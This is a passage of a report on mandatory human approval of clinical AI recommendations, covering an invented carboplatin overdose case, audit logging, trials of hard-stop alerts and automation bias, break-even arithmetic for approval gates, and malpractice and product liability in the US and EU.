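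A reviewer could do the same with the carboplatin draft by replacing the GFR of 90 with 50. The fault lay in the input data if the tool then drafted 375 mg, and in the tool itself if it still drafted 575 mg. The invented entry below would support that check and show who decided and on what information.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| AI proposal | Carboplatin 575 mg for a target AUC of 5, drafted at 13:52 by tool version 4.2 |
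| Data the tool used | GFR 90, from a blood test on 2 March |
| Newest result in the record at signing | GFR 50, from a blood test on 23 March, received at 13:40 |
| Rules applied | Chemotherapy rules, version 11; no hard stop triggered |
| What the screen showed | 575 mg and GFR 90, without the date of the test |
| What the signer opened | The draft, for six seconds; not the laboratory results |
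| First approval | Dr Okafor, on-call oncologist, chemotherapy privilege valid, password and device code, 14:10 |
| Decision | Accepted without changes or comment |
| Second approval | Ms Lind, oncology pharmacist, password and device code, 14:21 |
| What happened next | Order sent to the pharmacy at 14:21; nurse held the dose at 15:05 |

The row for the newest result matters most, because without it an investigator would see a GFR of 90, apply the formula and conclude that 575 mg was correct. The row for the screen is needed to treat Dr Okafor fairly, because the software did not show her the date she needed.

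The six seconds need careful interpretation. Dr Okafor may have read the laboratory results on another computer, and a colleague who left the draft open for ten minutes may have been at lunch. If managers use viewing time to rank staff, some will leave windows open to increase their recorded time.

The hospital also has to protect the log, especially if it may become evidence in a lawsuit. Wu and colleagues store in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that an entry altered later no longer matches its fingerprint. They would also regularly publish the latest fingerprint to an outside witness, because a privileged administrator could still replace the whole log. As a simpler safeguard, the controlled-drug rule requires the software to give each prescriber a monthly list of the prescriptions issued in her name, since she is the person most likely to notice one she never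 wrote.

### Where enforcement fails

If a role list is out of date, an oncologist who left in June may still have permission to sign in September, and her replacement may be unable to sign on his first day. The controlled-drug rule requires the hospital to remove a prescriber's permission on the day it discovers that she has left, so a late discovery delays the removal. Linking the role list to the hospital's employment and privileging records would help, provided that those records are up to date.

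The new oncologist may then borrow a colleague's login, which bypasses the gate and puts the wrong name in the log. The same thing happens when a doctor leaves a shared computer logged in and a resident signs from her account. Under the rule in eCFR, a prescriber who fails to secure her credentials can lose her registration. She must also report a lost signing device within one business day of discovering the loss, or she may be held responsible for prescriptions that someone else signs with it. The hospital should also make signing in quick, because people share logins when it is slow.

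During an outage, a hospital must choose between preventing unauthorised actions and keeping treatment available. ClinGuard "fails closed", meaning it authorises nothing if it can't verify its rules or write to its log. That is reasonable for carboplatin but dangerous when a patient with sepsis needs antibiotics. The controlled-drug rule is a useful model for a fallback. If an electronic prescription fails to reach the pharmacy, the prescriber can sign a printed copy that mentions the failure, and the pharmacist must check that nobody has already dispensed the electronic version. A hospital's paper procedure for chemotherapy needs a similar check so that a patient doesn't receive a second dose when the system comes back. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends practising a shutdown, partly because the fallback may depend on staff who don't work nights or weekends.

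Rules can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose the oncologists decide that a blood test should be no more than three days old, but the software still accepts tests up to seven days old. A draft based on a five-day-old test would pass, and the pharmacist may trust it more because the software has checked it. Wu and colleagues want every rule to have an owner, a review cycle and a decision about when to retire it. They add that software can record this work but can't supply the people to do it.

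Finally, some actions never reach the gate. Salfeld-Nebgen's design covers only the actions an institution designates as high-risk, and an ordering system has the same limitation. For example, an AI-written summary might include "carboplatin 575 mg", and the oncologist might type that figure into a new order. She would still have to sign, but the system would treat the dose as her own, so the hard stops for AI drafts would not apply and the log would not show the AI's involvement.

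Messages to patients can affect care even when no one places an order. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, reports that its clinicians use an Epic tool called Art to draft plain-language notes to patients about their test results, and that clinicians can review and edit the drafts. If a patient read in a note that her kidney result was fine when it wasn't, she might skip the repeat test, and a gate on drug orders would not prevent that. A hospital can look for such gaps by tracing twenty recent treatment decisions back to the person or software that first suggested each one.

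## What mandatory approval and human review achieve in trials

Mandatory approval can delay treatment and still let errors through, and trials have mostly studied these two weaknesses separately. The trials of blocked orders predate today's clinical AI and test fixed rules, such as a ban on prescribing two particular drugs together. Trials in which doctors receive wrong AI advice are recent, but most use written cases instead of real patients.

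### A blocked order for a blood thinner

The most informative trial of a hard stop began in August 2006 at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Strom and colleagues published the results in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the alert worked. The trial concerned prescriptions that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already had a policy that pharmacists phone any clinician who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

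Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident doctors, either to continue with the phone calls or to receive an alert that blocked the second drug. They call the alert a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get round it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the second option only seven times.

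The alert cut reordering of the drug by about half. Clinicians reordered it within ten minutes after 43% of the 194 alerts, compared with after 86.5% of the 148 orders in the phone-call group that would have triggered the alert. Strom and Schinnar report that the alert made reordering 88% less likely, but that figure is a reduction in odds. Ten minutes may have been too short to test the phone-call policy fairly, since the alert appeared at once and a pharmacist could take longer to call. The alert's effect was largest in the first three months and then kept shrinking, though the groups still differed at the end.

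An ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The four patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but four is a large share of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. Before the trial, the same board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the comparison group was ethical.

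These results don't show whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not establish how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

The danger of a block depends partly on what the clinician can do next. This alert directed the clinician to give up one of two drugs but did not ensure that the patient got a substitute. A hard stop on a draft carboplatin order with a three-week-old blood test is probably safer. The clinician can clear it by ordering a new test, and a day's wait is usually tolerable for that drug, but someone still has to notice that the order is stuck.

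### Workarounds and weaker alerts

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies, most of which found improvements in clinicians' actions, patients' health, or both. The usual reason for choosing a hard stop is that clinicians ignore milder alerts. Clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

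Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the user continue after giving a reason. Three favoured the hard stop. The fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients, although concern about such harm ended the Philadelphia trial.

Staff also found ways to avoid hard stops. In one study, a note template would not let doctors continue until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Documentation did not improve, and users said they avoided the template. In another, researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered an alert. In a third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a mandatory pain assessment, even if that left contradictions in the record.

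A false entry can be worse than a missing one, because the next clinician or AI system may rely on it. If a hospital blocks carboplatin drafts that use old blood tests, the software should take the test date directly from the laboratory, because an oncologist in a hurry could otherwise type in today's date. TechTarget also reports that staff accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals involved staff in the design and revised the alerts quickly, and perhaps where the alerts were rare.

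More recently, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts of all kinds, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Few studies measured patients' health, and most fell short on basic quality checks, such as accounting for seasonal changes in prescribing.

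Two of these results are relevant to the carboplatin draft. Alerts that compare a drug with a laboratory result improved prescribing in nine of 11 studies. But Bell and colleagues also cite a study by Desmedt and colleagues in which alerts did not significantly reduce wrong doses for patients with kidney failure.

In all of this research, a person writes the order and software checks it. An AI approval gate reverses those roles. The older trials can show how clinicians react to a block and what harm a delay may cause, but the value of an AI approval gate depends on how well the person checks. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider it a fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably catch an AI system's errors while caring for patients.

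### Physicians who received wrong answers

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested this assumption with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the recommendations were error-free, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

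*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with sound AI advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These gaps appeared even though consulting the AI was optional. About 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

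The average understates how much the flawed advice hurt performance on a single case, because both groups had sound advice for three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered performance by around 28 points on each of the other three.

The training did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. It may have helped a little, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals did measure their decisions without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support greatly improved those decisions, while incorrect advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were without AI.

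Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the proportion fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

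Participants in these experiments see far more AI errors than a hospital would accept from a tool it had bought. The results could therefore look worse than they would in practice, because a reader who trusted a good tool would seldom see a wrong answer. They could also look better, because people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty messages

A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closer to an approval gate, because each AI draft went to a doctor before anyone "sent" it. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafted replies to invented patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook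 a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts that contained four errors. On average, they missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

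Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four doctors must have edited each draft without correcting its error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those doctors' reviews as careful.

The study is small and has no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, and who can also overlook a blood clot. But the result is hard to attribute to doctors breaking the rules, because a doctor handled every draft and about two-thirds of the errors still got through.

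### Where review worked better

Pathologists were much better at catching AI errors in a randomised crossover trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI system that interprets lung tissue samples. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy as a result in only 12 readings. Some of the other 108 diagnoses may have been wrong with or without the AI, so the pathologists caught at most 90% of its errors. AI assistance improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

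The difference from the message study may come from what the reviewer can see. A pathologist can compare the AI's answer with the tissue in front of her. The doctor in the message study could catch the ketoacidosis only by noticing something the draft left out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Doctors with AI also often do better than doctors without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. This measures the benefit of giving doctors AI, but a hospital that wants to require a doctor's approval needs to know whether that review improves on the AI alone. The evidence on that is less favourable.

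*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial of treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat the model alone.

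*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. Written cases suit a language model because someone has already collected and typed up the facts. In practice, a doctor who talks to the patient may add information that these trials give everyone from the start.

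One randomised trial in ordinary care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors copied PreA, a chatbot that assisted with consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. These results are reassuring about copying, but they are little evidence that the doctors would have caught a wrong report, because the notes would also look alike if the doctors had hardly read what the chatbot produced.

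### Judging first, showing doubt and allowing time

One remedy is to have doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues tested this in a 2026 randomised trial, with AI giving either a first opinion or a second opinion after the physician's own judgement. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with either workflow than with conventional resources, but physicians and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone. This supports using AI in either order, but it doesn't establish that judging first catches more of the AI's mistakes.

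Physicians can also easily abandon an early judgement. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* answered cases both without the model and with it. They resisted 92% of its incorrect recommendations when the answer had no supporting source, but only 35% when it came with a citation that appeared to support it. Their acceptance of correct advice also rose from 34% to 77% with a supporting citation. The citations may not account for all of these differences, because the physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may rate its source generously.

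Explanations have a similar weakness, because they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* reports that in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A warning about uncertainty did better in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which involved 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families.

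Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we don't know whether a hospital needs both. If all three models miss the same problem, the physician sees a green light next to a wrong answer and might check less than she would with no light. For carboplatin, a plain warning that the record contains a newer blood test would be more useful than three models' assessments of the dose, because the oncologist can confirm it.

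The third remedy is to give reviewers fewer cases. The closest evidence comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology that added time pressure. Automation bias in its purest form occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but appeared to pull people's judgements closer to the AI's wrong output when it occurred. The experiment produced few cases of bias, so it could have missed an effect on frequency. Hurrying through one reading also differs from reviewing 40 drafts in a shift, so a hospital would have to test directly whether cutting the number to 20 led to better checks.

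Some of the reviewing work is avoidable. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors, reports that faulty drafts can also take up doctors' time. The easiest way to reduce reviewers' caseloads may be to stop producing drafts that they won't use.

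### A rule and a gate compared, with invented numbers

With an approval gate, no one can skip the check, but there may be less time for each case. A hypothetical example shows when a gate catches more errors than a written rule.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Under a written rule, staff review 70% of the recommendations, and wrong ones are as likely to be reviewed as correct ones. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors they review. Under an approval gate, they review all 1,000, and their catch rate may stay at 60% or fall to 40% because of the extra volume.

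| | Written rule | Gate, same catch rate | Gate, lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations reviewed | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 21 | 30 | 20 |
| Errors that reach patients | 29 | 20 | 30 |

The gate catches nine more errors if reviewers stay as careful as before, and one fewer if they don't. To find the break-even point, let *r* be the share that staff review under the rule, *c* their catch rate under the rule, and *g* their catch rate under the gate. With 50 errors, the rule catches 50 × *r* × *c* and the gate catches 50 × *g*. The number of errors cancels out, so the gate catches more only if

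*g* > *r* × *c* = 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

Mandatory approval does better than a written rule if reviewers catch errors at more than 70% of the rate they would under the rule. The doctors in the message study caught only about a third of the errors, but that alone doesn't count against mandatory approval, because a written rule would rely on the same doctors. If they caught 33% of errors under the rule, they would need to catch more than about 23% under mandatory approval for it to do better.

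Whether the gate helps could depend on review time. If each check takes three minutes, the rule requires 35 hours of review and the gate requires 50. If the hospital adds the gate without adding staff, reviewers must spread the same 35 hours over 1,000 cases, which leaves 2.1 minutes per check, or 70% of the original time. If the catch rate falls in proportion, it drops to 42% and the gate adds nothing. The gate does better if most errors are visible in the first minute, and worse if opening the laboratory results alone takes two and a half minutes.

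The example also assumes that staff skip cases at random, but a good pharmacist would skip the routine ones. If the 700 reviewed cases included 45 of the 50 errors, the rule would catch 27, and the gate would have to catch more than 54% of all errors to beat it. If staff skipped the complicated cases because they took longest, the rule would do much worse. Reviewers can also catch almost no errors under either method, as Cigna's batch denials suggest.

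Helping reviewers catch more of the errors they check can do more than making review compulsory. If the hospital kept its written rule and raised the catch rate from 60% to 90%, staff would catch about 31 of the 50 errors, slightly more than with the mandatory gate at 60%. No remedy has shown a gain nearly that large, but the arithmetic is a reason to fix the reviewer's screen before adding a second signature.

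### Adding the cost of delay

The gate in the example adds 300 reviews, 15 of wrong recommendations and 285 of correct ones. At the same catch rate, reviewers catch nine of the 15 errors, while 285 patients wait for correct care. That is about 32 waits for each extra error caught. If these are the only effects and the harms are equally serious, the gate is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least about 32 times as likely to harm a patient as a wait.

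For carboplatin, the gate is probably worth the delays. If one in five missed dosing errors and one in 1,000 waits cause serious harm, catching nine more errors prevents about 1.8 harms, while the 285 waits cause about 0.3. If the drafts are instead for antibiotics in sepsis, and one wait in 50 causes serious harm, the waits cause about 5.7 harms, three times as many as the gate prevents. These rates are invented too, but a hospital could replace them with estimates for each drug. At the lower catch rate, it wouldn't need those estimates, because the gate catches fewer errors than the rule and still adds the delays.

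Reviewers can also make correct recommendations wrong. In Google's guardrailed AMIE study, physicians worsened more diagnoses than they improved. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct recommendations they see, the extra reviews add about three errors, reducing the gate's gain from nine to six.

A targeted gate avoids much of this delay. Suppose the software holds only the 100 drafts that conflict with the newest laboratory result, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of those 40 errors would catch 24, three more than under the written rule, and only 60 correct drafts would wait. The other ten errors would pass without review, so the hospital would still want a pharmacist to check a sample of the drafts the software let through. The design also depends on a fast laboratory feed, because the software can't detect a conflict with a result it hasn't received.

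### The missing comparison

We found no trial that directly compares a written review rule with an approval gate for clinical AI. The Philadelphia trial is the closest equivalent because its comparison group worked under a hospital policy, but the similarity is limited. Its software applied one fixed rule about two drugs, and nobody had to judge whether an AI system's answer was right. More recently, *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of alert for an infection test at one hospital, which again tests how software should restrain a clinician.

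A hospital could directly compare a written rule with a gate by giving every ward the same dosing tool and screen, then randomly assigning some wards to the rule and others to the gate. If only the gated wards saw the date of the blood test, researchers could mistake the effect of the better screen for an effect of the gate. El Arab and colleagues want future studies to follow the whole process, including verification, correction, escalation and patient outcomes. For the dosing tool, that means measuring how many wrong doses reach patients, how long patients wait for treatment and how much time staff spend on reviews. Serious dosing errors are rare, so the trial would probably need many hospitals or a long run. Researchers could also plant faulty drafts, provided that a pharmacist intercepted any that staff approved.

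## Who answers when a patient is harmed

Researchers who plant a faulty dose in a trial can arrange for a pharmacist to intercept it. In ordinary care, the error may go unnoticed, and a patient who needs 375 mg of carboplatin may get 575 mg. Suppose that about three weeks later her platelets are so low that she bleeds into her brain and can no longer work. She needs money for her care, and someone has to decide whether the oncologist should keep treating patients and whether the dosing tool should stay in use.

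Different bodies make those decisions. A court can award damages only for an injury that a defendant is legally responsible for. A state medical board can restrict the oncologist's licence before any injury occurs, because a doctor who signs every draft unread is a danger to patients. The hospital can limit her privileges, repair the laboratory feed or suspend the tool.

Hospitals often leave the last of these jobs undone. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for duties that nobody clearly holds or carries out, and stresses that the law may still apply. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives an example in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who answered for 12 that went undiagnosed.

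The three processes can reach different results, but they also affect one another. When an insurer pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named American doctor, it must report the payment to a federal data bank that hospitals check before they grant privileges. If the patient settles with the hospital alone, the oncologist has no entry in the data bank for that settlement. So she has good reason to care whether the settlement names her, even if she pays none of it.

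### Suing the oncologist, the hospital or the developer

A negligence claim against the oncologist must show that she owed the patient a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes these elements as common to the United States and Germany. She clearly owed the patient a duty here. Whether she breached it depends on what a reasonably careful oncologist would have done, so experts would argue about whether such a doctor would sign for carboplatin for a patient with declining kidneys without checking the date of the blood test.

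Causation is hard to prove because some patients bleed even after a correct dose. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 in 100 such patients would have a serious bleed after 375 mg, and 25 in 100 after 575 mg. The extra drug then accounts for 15 of the 25 bleeds, or 60%, and the patient can argue that it more likely than not caused hers. If the rate after 375 mg were 15 in 100, the share would fall to 40%, and she could lose under the usual test even if everyone agreed that the dose was wrong.

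*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that opaque software makes causation even harder to prove. The dosing tool is easy to check because anyone can put a GFR of 50 into the formula. With software that reads scans, the patient may need the developer's help to find out what went wrong, even though the developer is one of the parties she might sue.

The hospital can be liable in two ways. If it employs the oncologist, it is generally liable for her negligence under vicarious liability, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many American doctors are not hospital employees, which makes this route less certain. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by ignoring a slow laboratory feed or by giving one doctor 40 drafts to check in half an hour. According to KFF, California passed a law in 2026 that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep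 their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Patients' lawyers there could cite it against a hospital that left its doctors no time to exercise that judgement.

The patient may prefer to sue the developer for product liability rather than negligence, because many product claims don't require her to prove that anyone was careless. She must instead prove a defect in the product or its warnings. Here she could argue that the tool should not have accepted a three-week-old blood test, or should at least have shown the date. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court also held that federal law bars most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which give their makers much less protection.

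In most American states, developers may have another defence, the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts created mainly for prescription drugs. Under it, the maker can meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning her doctor, who knows the patient and chooses the treatment. If the dosing tool's manual states that drafts may rely on blood tests up to 30 days old, the developer would argue that it warned the right person. That argument is weak if the manual went to the IT department and the oncologist never saw it. The doctrine also covers only warnings, so it doesn't excuse a bad design. And it fits poorly where no doctor reviews the output first, as in the later phases Utah has planned for Doctronic.

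A physician may be liable for trusting a wrong AI recommendation and also for failing to use an accurate tool that was available, according to *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026). Aiersilan proposes treating the physician and the AI together as a single responsible "dyad". That may fairly describe how they reached the decision, but a dyad has no licence, insurance or assets, so a court would still have to decide who pays what share of the damages.

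Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the oncologist, 50% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. If the hospital employs the oncologist, it pays both their shares, $800,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, some states would make the hospital pay the developer's $200,000 as well, and in others the patient would not receive it. Any indemnity in the supply contract only moves money between the defendants afterwards.

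### Europe's new product rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 that left doubt about whether software was a product, and it defines software, including AI, as one. A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the developer was careless. Companies that embed AI in medical devices or patient support programmes count as manufacturers under the Directive, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

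The Directive helps patients most by making claims easier to prove. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer may rebut these presumptions. It remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It can't use a contract to avoid its liability to the patient.

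These rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so a patient harmed by a copy that a hospital installed in 2025 would generally have to rely on the old rules. The AI Act's duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028, so for almost 20 months a developer could be liable without fault for a defective dosing tool that doesn't yet have to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

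National law still governs claims over the oncologist's judgement and usually requires proof of fault. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, for instance, lists harm, a causal link and fault as the conditions for holding a Romanian radiologist liable. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. A hospital faces the stricter product rules mainly if it builds its own tool or substantially modifies one it bought, because it can then count as a manufacturer.

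Only four European countries had standards on who is responsible when an AI system makes an error, according to a World Health Organization survey published in November 2025 and reported by Becker's Hospital Review.

### The same overdose, four ways

In each version below, the patient gets 575 mg instead of 375 mg and suffers the same injury. The screen never shows the date of the blood test.

| What happened | Most exposed | Evidence for the patient | Evidence for the defence |
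|---|---|---|---|
| Policy followed: the oncologist compares the draft with the latest result in the record, as the rule requires, but the newest result is stuck in the laboratory feed | The hospital, and perhaps the developer | Records of the delayed feed | For the oncologist, a log showing that she opened the results |
| Policy ignored: the newest result is in the record, but she signs without looking | The oncologist, and the hospital as her employer | The written rule, and a log with no sign that she opened the results | For the oncologist, records of her workload |
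| Gate approved without reading: the oncologist and the pharmacist each sign within seconds | Both of them, and the hospital | The times in the log | A record of what the screen left out |
| Gate misconfigured: hospital staff set the hard stop to check the age of the draft instead of the blood test, so the old result passes | The hospital, or the vendor if it did the set-up | The history of the settings | For the oncologist, proof that the screen showed "checks passed" |

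Following the policy doesn't fully protect the oncologist if other careful doctors would have noticed that a patient with declining kidney function had gone three weeks without a result, and would have ordered a new test regardless of the rule. But her compliance directs attention to the people who wrote the rule and tolerated the slow feed.

When a clinician ignores the hospital's policy, that policy becomes evidence against her and possibly against the hospital. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after being treated with a cast that was too tight. The Supreme Court of Illinois let the jury consider the hospital's bylaws and accreditation standards as evidence, though not conclusive proof, of what it should have done. Writing fewer rules does not seem safer, because the patient's lawyer can also ask why a hospital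 that bought a dosing tool had no rule for checking it. Having a rule that managers know nobody follows is much more dangerous.

The gate mostly changes what each side can prove. Under a written rule, the oncologist could testify that she had checked the kidney result, and it might be hard to show otherwise. With a gate, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the oncologist had the draft open for six seconds. Her best reply is that the screen hid the date and that she had 39 other drafts to sign. Both points help the patient's case against the hospital, so she may need a lawyer of her own. If the patient's lawyer also finds from her colleagues' logs that the whole department signs within ten seconds, the case against her becomes weaker and the case against the hospital stronger.

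The oncologist has a better defence if the gate was misconfigured, because the hospital told her that the software had checked the test. That defence is incomplete if the new result was also on her screen. The gate could also fail more seriously by sending the order to the pharmacy without a signature. The oncologist would then bear little responsibility because she never saw the draft, but the pharmacist would have to justify preparing an unsigned order.

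American states commonly keep a hospital's confidential review of an error out of court so that staff will speak frankly. The ordinary records behind the review, such as the audit log, usually remain available. Without the log, the patient may be unable to prove the defect, and the oncologist may be unable to prove what she couldn't see. If the hospital deletes the log after learning of the claim, the judge may tell the jury to assume that its contents were unfavourable to the hospital.

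### The physicians' boards and the physicians' association

American medicine has two main positions on who should answer when a patient is harmed. The first comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors. FSMB (2024) emphasises human accountability, and the federation's leaders have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI under the existing system. On this view, the inquiry into the 575 mg dose starts with the oncologist, because she chose to use the draft and signed it.

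The AMA objected at once to the principles. According to Law360, its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, said in May 2024 that the association had "a little bit of an issue" with them and that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. But Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes one panellist, Curtis, as telling physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Curtis also wanted developers to disclose what their tools can't do.

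On 29 October 2026 the AMA published its own liability framework, which gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm, because much of the development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It builds on the AMA's guidance from earlier that month, which assigned accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

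Those criteria work fairly well for the carboplatin dose. The oncologist had authority over the dose, the hospital controlled the laboratory feed and may have known that results came late, and the developer could have put a date on the screen at almost no cost. Given these facts, most people would probably blame the oncologist less. But the criteria can conflict. She had the most authority and perhaps the least knowledge, and somebody would still have to decide which matters more.

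The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A medical board has power only over the people it licenses, so it asks whether the doctor should have checked, while a court has to decide who pays. The board could reprimand the oncologist for signing in six seconds while the hospital and the developer paid most of the damages. But if a court used the FSMB's principles to divide damages, the developer could point to the physician's "ultimate" responsibility whenever its product failed.

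Concentrating responsibility on the physician may help prevent harm. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the possibility that clinicians become less vigilant when several parties share responsibility, because each feels less personally accountable. That is plausible, but concentrating responsibility on an oncologist can't help when they have only 45 seconds for each draft. Developers and hospitals also respond to incentives, and a developer that is never held liable for a missing date has little reason to add one.

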